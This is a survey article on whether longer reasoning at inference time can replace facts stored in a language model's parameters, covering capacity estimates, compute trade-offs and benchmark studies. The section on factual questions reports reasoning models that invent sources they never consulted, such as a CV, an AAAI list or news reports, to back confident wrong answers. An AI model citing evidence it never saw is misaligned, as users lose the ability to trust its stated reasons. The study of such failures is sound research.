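# Whether longer thinking at run time can replace knowledge stored in a language model

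## Storing an answer, deriving it, and looking it up

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it can answer a question in three ways. It can recall the answer from what it stored during training, derive the answer while it runs, or look it up in an external source such as a search index or a collection of documents. Programmers have long had to choose between the first two, either keeping a table of results in memory or recomputing each result when it is needed. Computer scientists call this the space–time trade-off. It has become relevant to language models because recent ones can write thousands of words of working on a single problem, and a model that can derive more might need to store less.

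### How a model produces an answer

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. They store everything the model can recall without outside help. Open models range from about a hundred million parameters to more than a trillion. Models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

The model makes one pass through its layers to produce each token. In the usual design, described by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, an embedding step turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, a stack of layers transforms those lists one layer at a time, and an output step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the next pass. Every pass uses the same number of layers, whether the question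 is the capital of France or the product of two large numbers. An ordinary model can therefore carry out a longer computation only by writing more tokens, each of which feeds into later passes.

A language model gets most of its facts in *pretraining*, when developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that the true next token gets a higher probability. It picks up facts because it predicts the end of "Paris is the capital of" better if its parameters hold the answer. For reasoning models, developers add a later stage, *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. It tries each problem many times, and developers adjust the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Because the training signal is little more than right or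 wrong, this stage can do a lot to change how a model works through a problem while adding few facts.

Much of that change appears in the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. The *reasoning budget* is how much of this thinking a model may or must do on one query, usually counted in tokens. Such thinking is one form of *test-time compute*, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines as extra computation after training to answer a specific query. Another form is sampling several answers and choosing among them.

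### What each route costs

Storing knowledge in a model takes parameters and training. Zhao gives a rule of thumb that training computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so doubling both quadruples the computation. The developer does this training once, so even a very large training run can add little computation per answer when spread over billions of queries. In a standard "dense" model, nearly all the parameters take part in every pass, so a larger store also increases the computation for each token. Mixture-of-experts models reduce this effect by running only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

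Derivation uses computation on every query, and the work on one query does nothing for the next. But an operator can vary the amount, allowing a short answer for an easy query and a long deliberation for a hard one. How much the extra computation helps depends on how close the model already is to answering correctly. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, called *pass@k*, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.2, ten attempts give 89%. Zhao stresses that attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, so they are not fully independent, and that a right answer among ten is useful only if something can pick it out. A system can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but it can check somebody's date of birth only by looking it up.

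Looking up an answer requires a datastore and a search. This is usually done through *retrieval augmentation*, in which software gives the model passages from an external collection while it answers. Someone has to gather the documents, index them and keep them current. Each query triggers a search, and the retrieved passages lengthen the text the model must process. But a datastore can hold far more than the model's parameters can, on cheaper hardware, and correcting a fact means editing a document instead of retraining the model. The quality of the collection and the search limits the quality of the answer.

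### How much a parameter can hold

Comparing these routes requires an estimate of how many parameters it takes to store a fact. A model's *knowledge capacity* is the amount of factual information its parameters can hold, measured in bits per parameter. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and singling out one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits.

Most later work starts from the estimate that a language model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to ten million people, drew a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random for each, and trained models from scratch on English biographies of them. Because random attributes leave no pattern to exploit, the amount of information in the data is known exactly, and comes to about 47.6 bits per person,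 excluding names. They then measured each model's error on the tokens that carry the facts and calculated the fewest bits its parameters must contain to reach that error. Models based on GPT-2, a design OpenAI published in 2019, reached 2 bits per parameter at their best across sizes from one million to half a billion parameters, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

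The figure of 2 bits per parameter was measured under good conditions, with each fact appearing about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, again with 100 appearances of each useful fact, the capacity for those facts dropped by a factor of twenty. Real pretraining text contains many rare facts and a lot of junk, so a deployed model probably holds much less than 2 bits per parameter of anything a user would ask about.

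Later estimates run from under 1 bit per parameter to nearly 4. They seem to differ mainly because the experimenters had their models store different things. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no sentences to parse and no names to connect with attributes. They measured how much shorter a code for the strings became when it could use the trained model, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. At the low end, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.78 bits for a family of small models trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2.00 for small add-on modules attached to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and treats that figure as a lower bound.

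Training effort also matters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies tuned and trained too little. They showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times, searched widely over training settings, and looked for the narrowest model that could reproduce all N random facts. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of N, but the total number of parameters grew much faster. Every entity had its own token, so the table of token vectors grew with the number of facts until it made up 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, they measured 0.72 to 1.80 bits per parameter on their five smallest datasets and 2.04 to 2.19 on the six largest. Zhu and colleagues also found about 2 bits per parameter, with or without running a model's layers repeatedly. For facts, 2 bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable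 working estimate after generous training, and probably right to within a factor of two.

### A multiplication table and a date of birth

Whether to store an answer, derive it or look it up depends on the question, as two examples show. The arithmetic is the author's own and assumes that each parameter stores 2 bits.

Suppose a model stored the product of every pair of four-digit numbers. Counting from 0000 to 9999, there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 pairs. Every product is below 10^8, so each entry takes about 27 bits. The full table takes about 2.7 billion bits, which would fill roughly 1.3 billion parameters. Storing a × b and b × a as one entry would save only half of that.

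*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a short procedure that can replace the table. It numbers the digits of both factors from the right, starting at zero. To get digit k of the product, it multiplies every pair of digits, one from each factor, whose positions add up to k, sums the results, and adds the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of that total is digit k, and the rest is the next carry. For two four-digit numbers, this takes sixteen small multiplications and a running sum. Storage shrinks from a hundred million entries to the hundred products of single digits, but the steps have to be carried out at every use.

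A short procedure may still be hard to learn. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer model on four-digit multiplication with all the intermediate steps written out, then removed the steps a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. By then the model was doing the intermediate work inside its forward passes, and it reached 100% accuracy. A model trained only on questions and answers stayed below 1%, and a twelve-layer version did no better, even though it had more room for the procedure.

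By contrast, a stranger's date of birth takes little space to store but cannot be derived from their name. Allen-Zhu and Li drew birth dates from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. Eight parameters can hold that, which is less than a single entry of the multiplication table needs. A model that never stored the date and cannot look it up can only guess. Longer thinking does not supply the missing bits, and information theory makes this limit exact.

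Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, describe the contrast between storing and deriving in general terms, for databases of logical statements rather than neural networks. If we go through the statements in order and delete each one that follows from those still there, we are left with a core that the system has to store. The deleted statements are shortcuts, which the system may keep to avoid deriving them again. Whether a shortcut is worth keeping depends on how much storage it takes, how much derivation it saves and how often the query recurs. On this reasoning, the products of single digits are worth keeping because every multiplication uses them, but the product of 4,817 and 2,963 is needed too rarely. A date of birth belongs to the core however rarely anyone asks for it, because it can't be derived from the other statements.

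Models in use seem to show the same split between stored and derived answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) assembled 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure (the year a minor museum opened, the speciality of a little-cited researcher), and excluded any whose answer could be derived by rule. Across 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, which is expected if the score reflects storage more than computation. Newer models gained only 0.13 points a month over older ones of the same size, too little to distinguish from zero. By contrast, Li cites a trend in which capability per parameter on reasoning benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months.

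The first of these results, the link between model size and score, is partly built in, because Li discarded questions that a smaller reference model answered and a larger one missed. That filter is less likely to explain the flat trend over time. The flat trend matters more here because better training methods have reduced the number of parameters needed for reasoning but not for obscure facts.

Most real questions require both stored facts and derivation. Working out which of two composers lived longer takes four stored dates, two subtractions and a comparison. A medical diagnosis draws on many facts about diseases and on a chain of inference from the patient's symptoms. Sometimes the answer does not show whether the model recalled or derived it. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2^100, where a model may have memorised the 31 digits or computed them. In a mixed question, longer thinking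 can supply the part that follows from what the model has already stored, but the size of that part is rarely obvious beforehand. Experiments are therefore needed to find out for which questions more test-time compute can replace more stored knowledge.

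## A small model that thinks longer against a model fourteen times larger

A developer with computation to spare can train a larger model or let a small one work longer on each question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (August 2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons of the two. They gave a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family extra computation at test time and compared it with a model that had about fourteen times as many parameters and answered each question once. The models are weak by today's standards, but many later studies build on the paper's method and calculations.

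The questions came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, with 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. Snell and colleagues chose it because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it. Their comparison therefore tests how well a model reasons with knowledge it already has, and it cannot show whether longer thinking makes up for a missing fact.

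### Searching and revising

The baseline was *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes N complete solutions independently, and a *verifier*, a second model trained to judge solutions, scores each one. Snell and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. They then tried two ways to get better results from the same number of samples.

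One method was to search with a process reward model, a verifier that scores every step of a solution. To train it without human labels, the researchers ran many continuations from each step of a sampled solution and recorded how often these ended in the right answer. The verifier learned to predict that rate. In *beam search*, the most successful of their search methods, the model writes a number of possible first steps, for example sixteen. The verifier scores them, the software keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, which makes sixteen again. This repeats until the solutions are complete or forty rounds have passed.

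Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with many samples it often did worse. This is probably because a harder search finds solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. A more elaborate search, which looked a few steps ahead before scoring each step, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

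The other way was to let the model revise its earlier answers. Asking a model of that time to correct its own mathematics helped little, so Snell and colleagues trained theirs to do it. They sampled 64 answers to each question and built training examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. They preferred wrong answers worded similarly to the right one, so that the model would learn to correct an attempt rather than ignore it. The trained model kept improving well past four revisions. But it also changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the final answer still had to be chosen from all the attempts by a vote or a verifier.

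The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the test questions into five equal groups by how often the model got each one right in 2,048 tries. On easier questions, spending the whole budget on successive revisions worked best, since the first attempt was often nearly right. A mix of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder questions. Beam search became less accurate on the two easiest groups as its budget grew, but it helped on the third and fourth. No method made much progress on the fifth group, the hardest.

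By choosing the best method for each difficulty group, Snell and colleagues could beat or nearly match best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. With revisions, 64 samples did better than best-of-N with 256, and with search, 16 samples came close to best-of-N with 64. They report a gain of more than four times in their summary, but two to four times in their closing discussion. Both figures leave out the 2,048 tries per question used to measure difficulty, which is eight times the 256-sample budget. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with far less computation and without the true answers. When they grouped the questions by the verifier's scores instead of the true answers, the results were similar, except that search lost some of its gain at large budgets.

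### The exchange rate between training and thinking

To compare the small model with the large one fairly, we need to know how much extra thinking the small model can do before the two have cost the same. Write P for the small model's parameters, T for the number of training tokens, and U for the number of tokens the large model would generate over its working life. Training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token, and generating text costs about 2. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, therefore costs

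6MPT + 2MPU.

The small model costs 6PT to train. If it generates m times as many tokens as the large one would, its total is

6PT + 2PUm.

Setting the two totals equal and solving for m gives

m = M + 3(M − 1) × T/U.

The first term reflects that the small model uses only 1/M as much computation per token. The second is the computation saved in training, spread over all later use.

If M = 14 and the model generates as many tokens as it was trained on, m is 14 + 39 = 53, so the small model can write 53 tokens for every one from the large model. If the operator generates ten times as many tokens as there were in training, m falls to about 18, and at a hundred times it is 14.4. At a tenth of the training tokens, it is 404. So a developer who trains a model for a short research project can use a smaller one and let it think hundreds of times longer, while a company with a very popular product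 gets little more than the factor of 14 that comes from using less compute per token.

How much 14 or 53 attempts help depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and something can always pick out the right answer, the pass@k formula from the previous section gives a model that succeeds 5% of the time a 51% chance of getting a question right at least once in 14 attempts, and a 93% chance in 53. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, the chances are 1.4% and 5.2%.

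Snell and colleagues compared the models at three levels of use, with the number of tokens generated at 0.16, 0.79 and 22 times the number in training. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, a doctoral thesis (Snell, 2026), reports numerical results for the same experiment. The table shows the relative change in accuracy when the small model with revisions replaces the large one. Its second column is calculated with the formula above.

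| Tokens generated per training token | Extra tokens for the small model (m) | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | +21.6% | +27.8% | +11.8% |
| 0.79 | 63 | +16.7% | +3.5% | −11.9% |
| 22 | 16 | +5.4% | −24.3% | −37.2% |

The small model won on easy questions at every level of use. On hard questions it won only when it could think roughly 258 times as long, and under heavy use it lost on medium questions too. Search guided by the verifier did worse than revision. It was 19.1% ahead on easy questions under light use, but 35.6% behind on medium questions under moderate use and 52.9% behind on hard questions under heavy use. More pretraining was the better use of computation for the most difficult of the five original groups, where extra samples had barely helped.

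Several features of the set-up favour the small model. The large model gave a single answer, without a verifier or any revisions, so the experiment does not show what happens when both models think. The formula leaves out the compute needed to run the verifier. Snell and colleagues also used the true answers to help choose the method for each question in this comparison. However, their definition of a hard question works against the small model. They defined it as one that the small model almost never gets right, so sampling that model again is almost certain to give poor results. This definition does not guarantee that a larger model will do better on those questions, but the larger model did.

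It is less clear why the larger model did better on those questions. It may have stored more theorems and standard tricks from the same training text, or it may carry out more of the reasoning correctly in each pass. MATH problems require both knowledge and reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

In 2026 Snell still held that computation in pretraining and at test time cannot replace each other one for one. Part of the argument concerns facts. Snell and co-workers had trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. The copies mostly picked up its style, though paid raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. Training on more of ChatGPT's outputs did not improve the copies' answers to factual questions and sometimes made them worse, whereas starting from a larger base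 model steadily helped. Training on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of question did close much of the gap on that kind, so a small model can learn a chosen set of facts this way, but apparently not a broad one.

### The best size depends on the budget

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) drew repeated samples from models of every size, testing first the Pythia family on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the computation budget per question was small, many samples from a small model beat a few from a large one at the same budget. As the budget grew, the small models stopped improving and the larger ones overtook them. According to the relationship they fitted, the best model size grows about sevenfold when the budget grows tenfold.

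They also proved that the accuracy of majority voting levels off. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, so accuracy over a set of questions converges exponentially fast to the share of questions on which that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough samples, pass@k approaches 100%, but the vote almost certainly picks the wrong answer. Weighting the votes by a verifier's scores can move the limit but does not remove it. The theorem applies to facts as much as to arithmetic. If a model never stored a date of birth and favours a particular wrong one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that wrong date.

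On MATH and GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics needed about half the computation of a related 34-billion-parameter model to reach similar accuracy. A better search helped more than the choice of size. Wu and colleagues designed a search that generates more continuations from the steps a verifier rates highly, and with 32 solutions per question the 7-billion model reached 46.8% on MATH. The 34-billion model reached 46.7% with ordinary sampling and weighted voting, using 64 solutions and about eight times the computation. With the improved search, the larger model reached 49.2%. All these results used a 34-billion-parameter verifier, so someone who wanted the small model's low computation per token would still need a large network to score its solutions.

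### Training a model that will answer many times

So far the models were already trained, and the only choice was how to use them. A developer who knows in advance that users will draw many samples per question should take that into account when deciding how large a model to train and for how long. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) quantified this effect in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* and called the result Train-to-Test scaling laws.

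Their starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters P and training tokens T:

loss = E + A/P^α + B/T^β.

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of many training runs. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT floating-point operations, so with a fixed compute budget, more parameters means fewer tokens. The best balance is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

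Roberts and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with one for k attempts, the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task, and added a term for the number of attempts:

loss = E + A/P^α + B/T^β + G/k^γ.

They then fixed a second budget, for inference. Generating one token in each of k samples takes about 2Pk operations, where P is the number of parameters, so a model half the size can generate twice as many samples. It can also be trained on twice as many tokens for the same training budget. Halving the model therefore worsens the parameter term but improves the data and sample terms. Chinchilla balances only the parameter and data terms. When the sample term is included, the best model is smaller and trained for much longer.

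They also fitted a second version, which predicts pass@k directly. It has to allow for some questions being much harder than others. If a model answers half the questions on a test correctly half the time and never answers the other half correctly, its average success rate is 25%, and putting that into the formula for ten attempts gives 94%. The true figure is about 50%, because extra attempts don't help on questions the model never gets right. Roberts and colleagues therefore described the spread of success rates across questions by a beta distribution whose shape depends on the model's predicted loss, and averaged pass@k over that. With this version, the predicted best model size was even smaller than with the first.

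Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They trained 21 of these themselves to cover small models with long training, which earlier collections had left out. When they fitted the laws to the other 85 alone and predicted the 21, the first version was off by 2.8% and the second by 8.4%, and both predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

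They also compared the models directly, with equal budgets for training and inference. The table gives pass@k for the best small, long-trained model and for the model that is best by the conventional rule, with parameter counts in brackets.

| Task | What the model has to supply | Small, long-trained | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | A common fact, such as a capital city | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
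| Arithmetic | The end of a short worked sum | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Causal common sense | An everyday regularity | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
| Spatial reasoning | Where an object inside a container is | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| SciQ | A science answer, with a supporting passage | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| OpenBookQA | A science fact combined with common knowledge | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
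| ARC-Easy | An elementary science answer | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

Under the compute formulas, the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, over 3,000 per parameter, and could draw 27 samples. The 901-million-parameter model was trained on fewer than 5 billion tokens and could draw one. The small models performed better on every task. They still performed better after further training on the three science tasks, although the advantage of very long training was then smaller.

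There are two reasons to doubt that the knowledge row shows repeated sampling replacing stored facts. The small model was trained on over ten times as much text as the large one, so each fact had more chances to appear in its training data. The questions were also about widely known facts, such as the capital of Egypt, which even a model with 84 million parameters can store. The best model size for this task was more than twice the best size for arithmetic, which is consistent with facts needing more storage.

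The other difficulty is that the figures use pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k answers is correct. A user who gets several different answers when asked for the capital of Egypt cannot tell which is right without looking it up, so for facts these figures overstate how useful the small model would be.

The tasks also required little derivation. In the published arithmetic examples, the text contains the steps and the model adds a short completion. The inference budget covers repeated short answers but not a long chain of thought. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, while the forecasts extend to training budgets hundreds of thousands of times larger than those tested. Roberts and colleagues leave tests at larger scale to future work. Developers have moved toward training smaller models on more data anyway, mainly to make each answer cheaper. The 7-billion-parameter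 version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 290 per parameter.

Developers can also keep a model the same size and stop training it sooner. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), from researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo, describes a procedure for choosing a partly trained model and a sampling method that together match the fully trained model's accuracy. It saved up to 92% of the training computation. Roberts and colleagues fix both budgets and look for the best accuracy, while this procedure aims to minimize training computation, so the two results don't conflict. The extra computation needed for answering eventually uses up the saving, a tradeoff that a rule based on training computation alone would leave out. The paper derives a bound for when that happens.

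### When memory is the limit

Comparisons of reasoning models at equal computation have produced conflicting results for small models. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), models of 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models of more than 30 billion by reasoning at greater length, and used less computation in total. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Small models trained on examples of long reasoning wrote answers 7 to 15 times longer than ordinary models of the same size, and a larger ordinary model usually needed less computation to reach a given accuracy. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters needed a fifth of the training computation to match a reasoning model with 3 billion.

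The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. The first study relies heavily on competition mathematics, which requires a lot of derivation. The second covers a broader range of tasks, including general questions where long derivations may help less. The gap in the second study also narrowed as models grew, and might close above 14 billion parameters.

Counting operations also understates the computing resources that long thinking needs. As a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a *key-value cache* and reads through that cache for each new token, so the total amount of reading grows with the square of the length. Small models don't have proportionally small caches. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models from Alibaba. The version with 0.6 billion parameters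 takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. The version with 32 billion parameters needs only 8 gigabytes for a cache of the same length.

Small models lost most of their advantage when Sadhukhan and colleagues counted memory reads as well as computation. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, extra resources were better used on a larger Qwen3 model up to about 14 billion parameters, and on longer thinking after that. In another family, made by training Qwen models on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the change came at about 7 billion. These thresholds depend on engineering. Longer thinking needs far fewer resources if the model reads only a selected part of its cache at each step, and this raised accuracy by as much as 60 percentage points when resources were limited.

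A phone or a single graphics card sets a stricter limit, because the parameters and the cache must fit into a fixed amount of memory. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide this memory. They ran over 1,700 configurations, mostly of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and varied the reasoning budget from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens. If a model stopped early, they appended the word "Wait" and had it continue. They also compared storing each parameter in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits loses some accuracy but frees memory for a larger model or a longer chain of thought.

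The best way to divide memory between model size and thinking length changed when the model reached about 4.2 gigabytes, the effective size of a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. Below that size, a larger model was a better use of memory than longer thinking. On AIME problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000, although both needed about 2.6 gigabytes. Above that size, it was better to extend the thinking until accuracy stopped rising. On a set of programming problems with about 10.5 gigabytes available, a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits with 22,000 tokens solved 65%, while a 14-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits, with room for only 6,000 tokens, solved 27%.

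A small model does not always gain by thinking longer, even on problems that consist almost entirely of steps. Apparently it has to be good enough at each step for a long chain of them to help. The threshold was somewhat lower on MATH500, the same 500 problems that Snell and colleagues used, which are easy for these models. Forcing a model to think longer than it needed to on those problems sometimes lowered its accuracy.

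Drawing several samples and voting on them followed the same pattern and was worthwhile only above the threshold. Adding a separate verifier, as Snell and Wu and their colleagues had done, was a poor use of memory throughout. The verifier Kim and colleagues tried took up 13 gigabytes and gave little gain over a simple vote. Working on many queries at once favours larger models, because all the queries share one copy of the parameters while each needs its own cache. With sixteen queries at a time, the smallest model was not the best choice at any memory budget.

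Kim and colleagues also tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry that they class as knowledge-intensive. For mathematics and programming, it was usually better to have fewer parameters at 8 or 16 bits each, while for the science questions it was better to have more parameters at 4 bits each. They suggest that mathematical reasoning depends on numerical precision, while knowledge depends on the number of parameters. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that doubling the precision of parameters hardly increased what a model could memorise. But GPQA questions also require a good deal of reasoning, so we cannot tell from a model's score how much of the gain from longer thinking would remain on purely factual questions.

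## Fourteen reasoning models given more time on factual questions

*Closed-book questions*, which a model must answer without search or documents, test recall more directly than GPQA does. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested fourteen reasoning models on such questions and varied how long each one thought. The National University of Singapore team published the study in September 2025 and later added experiments run as late as March 2026. For most of the models, thinking beyond a modest amount added few right answers and often added wrong ones.

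### How the study worked

The questions came from three collections. SimpleQA (800 questions used) asks for single facts, such as who received an engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric (600) reflects what people look up, for example "highest hockey stadium in india". FRAMES (824) often requires several steps. For example, a model asked to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died has to recall the year he died and then match an album to it.

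The researchers lengthened the thinking in different ways for different models. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accept a thinking budget in tokens. For the Qwen3 models and three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the researchers added the same "Wait" prompt that Kim and colleagues used, up to twelve times.

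Most of the models got an instruction to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not get this instruction, because with it they declined more than 80% of the questions. A grading model then marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When people checked 300 of these marks, they disagreed with two.

Wrong and unattempted answers need separate counts because a model can raise its accuracy by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of questions right against 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

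### Few more right answers, many more wrong ones

At higher effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points in accuracy when its thinking nearly tripled. For the models that had to continue after "Wait", accuracy rose and fell without a trend.

These tests could have missed a real improvement of two or three points, even though asking the same questions at every level reduces the noise in a comparison. With 800 questions and an accuracy of 40%, the margin of error is about 3.4 points either way.

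The share of wrong answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, it rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as the model's average thinking grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, when each did more than eight times as much thinking.

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions at two levels of thinking to find out where the new errors came from. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two tests, the figure was above 85%. Longer thinking mostly led the model to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, and many of those attempts failed. It seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one.

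Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers when they had more time to think. At high effort, Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rate fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA. But neither model recalled many more facts. Of the earlier SimpleQA errors that each model avoided, Grok-3 mini avoided 93% by declining to answer, and the DeepSeek model 89%.

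Accuracy rose clearly in some cases. Both Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on SimpleQA when their budget went from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they did not improve further at 2,048. At 256 tokens they often ran out of room before finishing. One FRAMES question asked who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the new birth year, 1958, and then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it went on to 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b also gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing further at high effort, which more than doubled their thinking again. This pattern fits a test that requires combining several facts, since a model has little left to work out once it has combined them.

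By contrast, when models drew fifteen answers and took a vote instead of answering once, all five models tested gave fewer wrong answers, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. But o3-mini was no more accurate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only four points on SimpleQA. Most of the avoided errors became "I don't know", probably because a guessing model tends to name a different year or person each time, which splits the vote among the guesses and lets "I don't know" win.

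The accuracy result does not seem to depend on telling the models they may decline to answer. Without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3-mini still gained almost no accuracy on SimpleQA from longer thinking. All the models guessed more at every level of thinking, and Qwen3-8B got over 90% of the questions wrong.

### Invented support for a guess

An example from gpt-oss-20b suggests how longer reasoning can end in a confident error. A SimpleQA question was about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, the model listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 in its reasoning, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it tried several other years before writing "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, that it recalled reading the announcement, and that the list on AAAI's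 website included him for that year. It had no access to any of these sources. After several rounds of this, it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005. The correct year was 1993, which the model had ruled out early in its reasoning by wrongly stating that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did much the same when asked the amount of a bond that a Florida jail recorded in 2006, which was $3,000. With 256 tokens, it stopped before reaching a figure and declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its thinking included the claim that CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave $2 million, although the model had no access to any of them.

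Zhao and colleagues call this pattern *confirmation bias*, after the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also measured how far into the reasoning the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA it appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. If the high-effort reasoning is eight times as long, the wrong answer still appeared after about three times as many tokens as at low effort. Over 80% of the high-effort reasoning came after that point, and there the model often repeated the answer alongside invented details. The detailed evidence comes mainly from one small model, so it is uncertain how common the pattern is in larger ones.

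Longer thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes trivia questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly when they responded immediately but got wrong after thinking. In these cases the model often seemed to have the fact stored, but while thinking it confused one person or thing with another or relied on unsupported associations.

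### Why thinking cannot add a missing fact

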